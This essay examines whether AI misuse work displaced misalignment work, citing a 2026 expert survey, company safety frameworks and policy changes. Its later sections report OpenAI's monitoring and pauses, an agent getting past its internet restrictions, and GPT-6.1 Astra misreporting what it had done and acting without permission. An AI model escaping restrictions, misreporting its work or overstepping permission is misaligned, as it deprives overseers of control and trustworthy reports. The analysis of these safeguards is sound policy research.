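Of the two risks, only the second could be catastrophic, yet it ranks lower. For anyone mainly worried about catastrophe, misalignment ranks close behind weapons and cyberattacks in the survey. Misalignment ranked well ahead of them in the 2020 survey of safety researchers, but that survey covered only existential catastrophes and set no deadline for them, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

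The survey also contains a rough measure of attention. Of the 272 experts, 125 said they had expertise in misalignment and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. This suggests that misuse had not drawn nearly everyone away from misalignment. But the figures depend on whom the organizers reached. Of the 826 invitees whose responses they could track, only 163 completed the survey. Only nine of the 272 experts worked at frontier AI companies, where much of the testing for misuse takes place.

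In a comment under Slattery's forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they hardly changed, the experts may have been estimating dangers that exist with or without AI. This would probably inflate the figure for weapons more than the one for misalignment, because terrorists and hostile states existed before AI.

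Even perfect estimates of the risks wouldn't settle how to divide a budget, because that also depends on how much the next dollar would reduce each risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts how well any particular precaution would work. When asked to imagine precautions being taken, the experts lowered their estimates for misalignment and for weapons by about the same proportion.

### Governments had little to take away

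The complaint that misuse crowded out misalignment has the best evidence in policy, at least if it means that the two received unequal attention. None of the three leading companies' first safety frameworks had a category only for misalignment. When the US institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, its list of risks omitted loss of control, which Biden's order had included less than two years earlier.

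The United States comes closest to being a case where a government withdrew attention it had once given to misalignment. But Lutnick attacked the whole idea of safety regulation and kept the risks that sounded like national security, so the change of government probably did more to reduce that attention than the focus on misuse did. Elsewhere there was little to displace, because hardly any government had a policy on misaligned AI before 2023. Loss of control entered the Bletchley declaration, the European code and California's law alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Ministers who became involved because of terrorism may have learned about misalignment as a result.

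Defenders of the work on misuse can also argue that it built things misalignment work later needed. A company that already has capability thresholds, tests before release, outside testers and a duty to report incidents can apply them to a model's own conduct. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies typically call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and that the three it compared all expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. All of this is useful against a misaligned model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has since taken the process the company uses for severe risks from released models and extended it to some models used only inside the company, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

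This defense is partly right, but it gives misuse too much credit. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, when it was still the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team. Shevlane and colleagues also planned tests for both misuse and misalignment from the start. It is fairer to say that people worried about misalignment designed much of the procedure, and that companies applied it first to misuse because they could measure it.

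The procedure also has a limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds use what a model can do as a stand-in for risk. They argue that this works poorly for risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as harm to fundamental rights. Much the same is true of misalignment. OpenAI knew before July 2026 that its models were good at hacking, but it hadn't worked out what 1,200 of them would do when many of their tasks were impossible.

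### The harms already occurring

A third group thinks that attention to both misuse and misalignment has displaced work on harms that already exist. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter dwelt on imagined dangers and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. From their point of view, the debate over whether engineered viruses or rogue machines deserve more money leaves out these harms.

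The AI Now Institute and many others have defended this view in print, and policy offers better evidence for it than for the complaint about misalignment. Kyle explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech from the British institute's work when he renamed it, and no government has excluded misalignment so plainly. The capability thresholds in company frameworks also don't suit these harms, a point Ziosi and colleagues make about fundamental rights.

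The experts in the 2026 survey also gave this view some support. After weapons and cyberattacks, their most common concerns were the centralization of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%, tied with dangerous capabilities). With practical precautions, their estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks, including inequality and environmental harm, but fell below 10% for misalignment.

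But the evidence mainly shows that an institute or a framework left these harms out, and other offices in the same governments work on them. Showing that those offices lost anything would require comparing their spending before and after 2023, and no one has published such a comparison for AI.

### What changed after July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether misuse and misalignment compete for the same resources. It made misalignment suddenly more urgent, so if they do compete, the response should have taken resources away from work on misuse.

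OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pause was a response to both the attack and early evidence that Astra might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking, which OpenAI had written largely with human attackers in mind. A test for misuse therefore helped give alignment work more time.

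The company also extended its monitoring. Classifiers now examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look at what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. This is one of the few published figures for the resources a precaution against misalignment requires. OpenAI drew those resources from research and product work rather than by removing filters against misuse. Many research projects had to wait while OpenAI rebuilt the systems they ran on, and it moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

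Anthropic made similar changes, announcing on August 31 that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In this case there was a trade-off, since the cyber evaluations were partly tests for misuse. But Anthropic stopped them because they had become dangerous, apparently not to free up money or staff for other work.

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also dropped the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, which Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of what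 users would do with it, whereas its concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behavior.

The same week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. Ideally, each document would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't yet make its own as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

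This would add a checkpoint during training, before a model has customers who might misuse it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, kept frontier training off the live internet, and had accepted slower releases as a result.

Policy changed less. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. Such rules could cover a model that attacks a company on its own as well as one that helps a criminal, but whether they did would depend on what their tests measured.

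OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose in these announcements how many people moved to alignment or what they now spend on it. The announcements are also the companies' own accounts, which they wrote while regulators and senators were investigating. The pauses and the canceled release are better evidence than the promises, because the companies visibly gave something up. As far as outsiders can tell, work on misalignment grew after July without a matching decline in work on misuse. OpenAI's next models refused more cyber requests than Astra had.

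### Competition as the rival explanation

That pattern fits the reason Leike gave in 2024 better than it fits the idea that attention to misuse crowded out work on misalignment. If products take the resources, work on both misuse and misalignment should get less while a company is racing and more when something forces it to slow down.

Saeri and colleagues see competition as an obstacle to safety work in general, because a developer that slows down bears the burden while others get most of the benefit. Peter Slattery, one of the study's researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that developers and governments have limited incentives to slow down or to invest enough in safety. OpenAI also believes its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and wants shared rules so that each developer knows what its rivals have to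 do, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post.

Work on misuse can crowd out work on misalignment even when AI companies are competing, and the competition may be what makes this possible. A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, of whom 25 work on misuse and 25 on misalignment. If it moves ten people from misalignment to misuse, misalignment loses 40% of its staff. The company could replace all ten by moving about 1% of the 950 people who work on everything else. One safety team has to shrink for the other to grow only if the company's leaders have capped safety staff at 50, which they are more likely to do the more closely they are racing other companies.

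Competition also puts unequal pressure on the two teams. A chatbot that helps a terrorist could bring lawsuits, new laws and the loss of large customers, so a company in a race still has a selfish reason to keep its misuse team. Before July 2026, it had much less reason to fear that its own models would embarrass it. This could explain why misuse work got ahead inside companies even if it took no funding from misalignment work. It would also mean that the gains since July depend on how long the embarrassment lasts. Zvi suggested in September that Anthropic, then in the lead, could hold off on releasing a new top model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released one.
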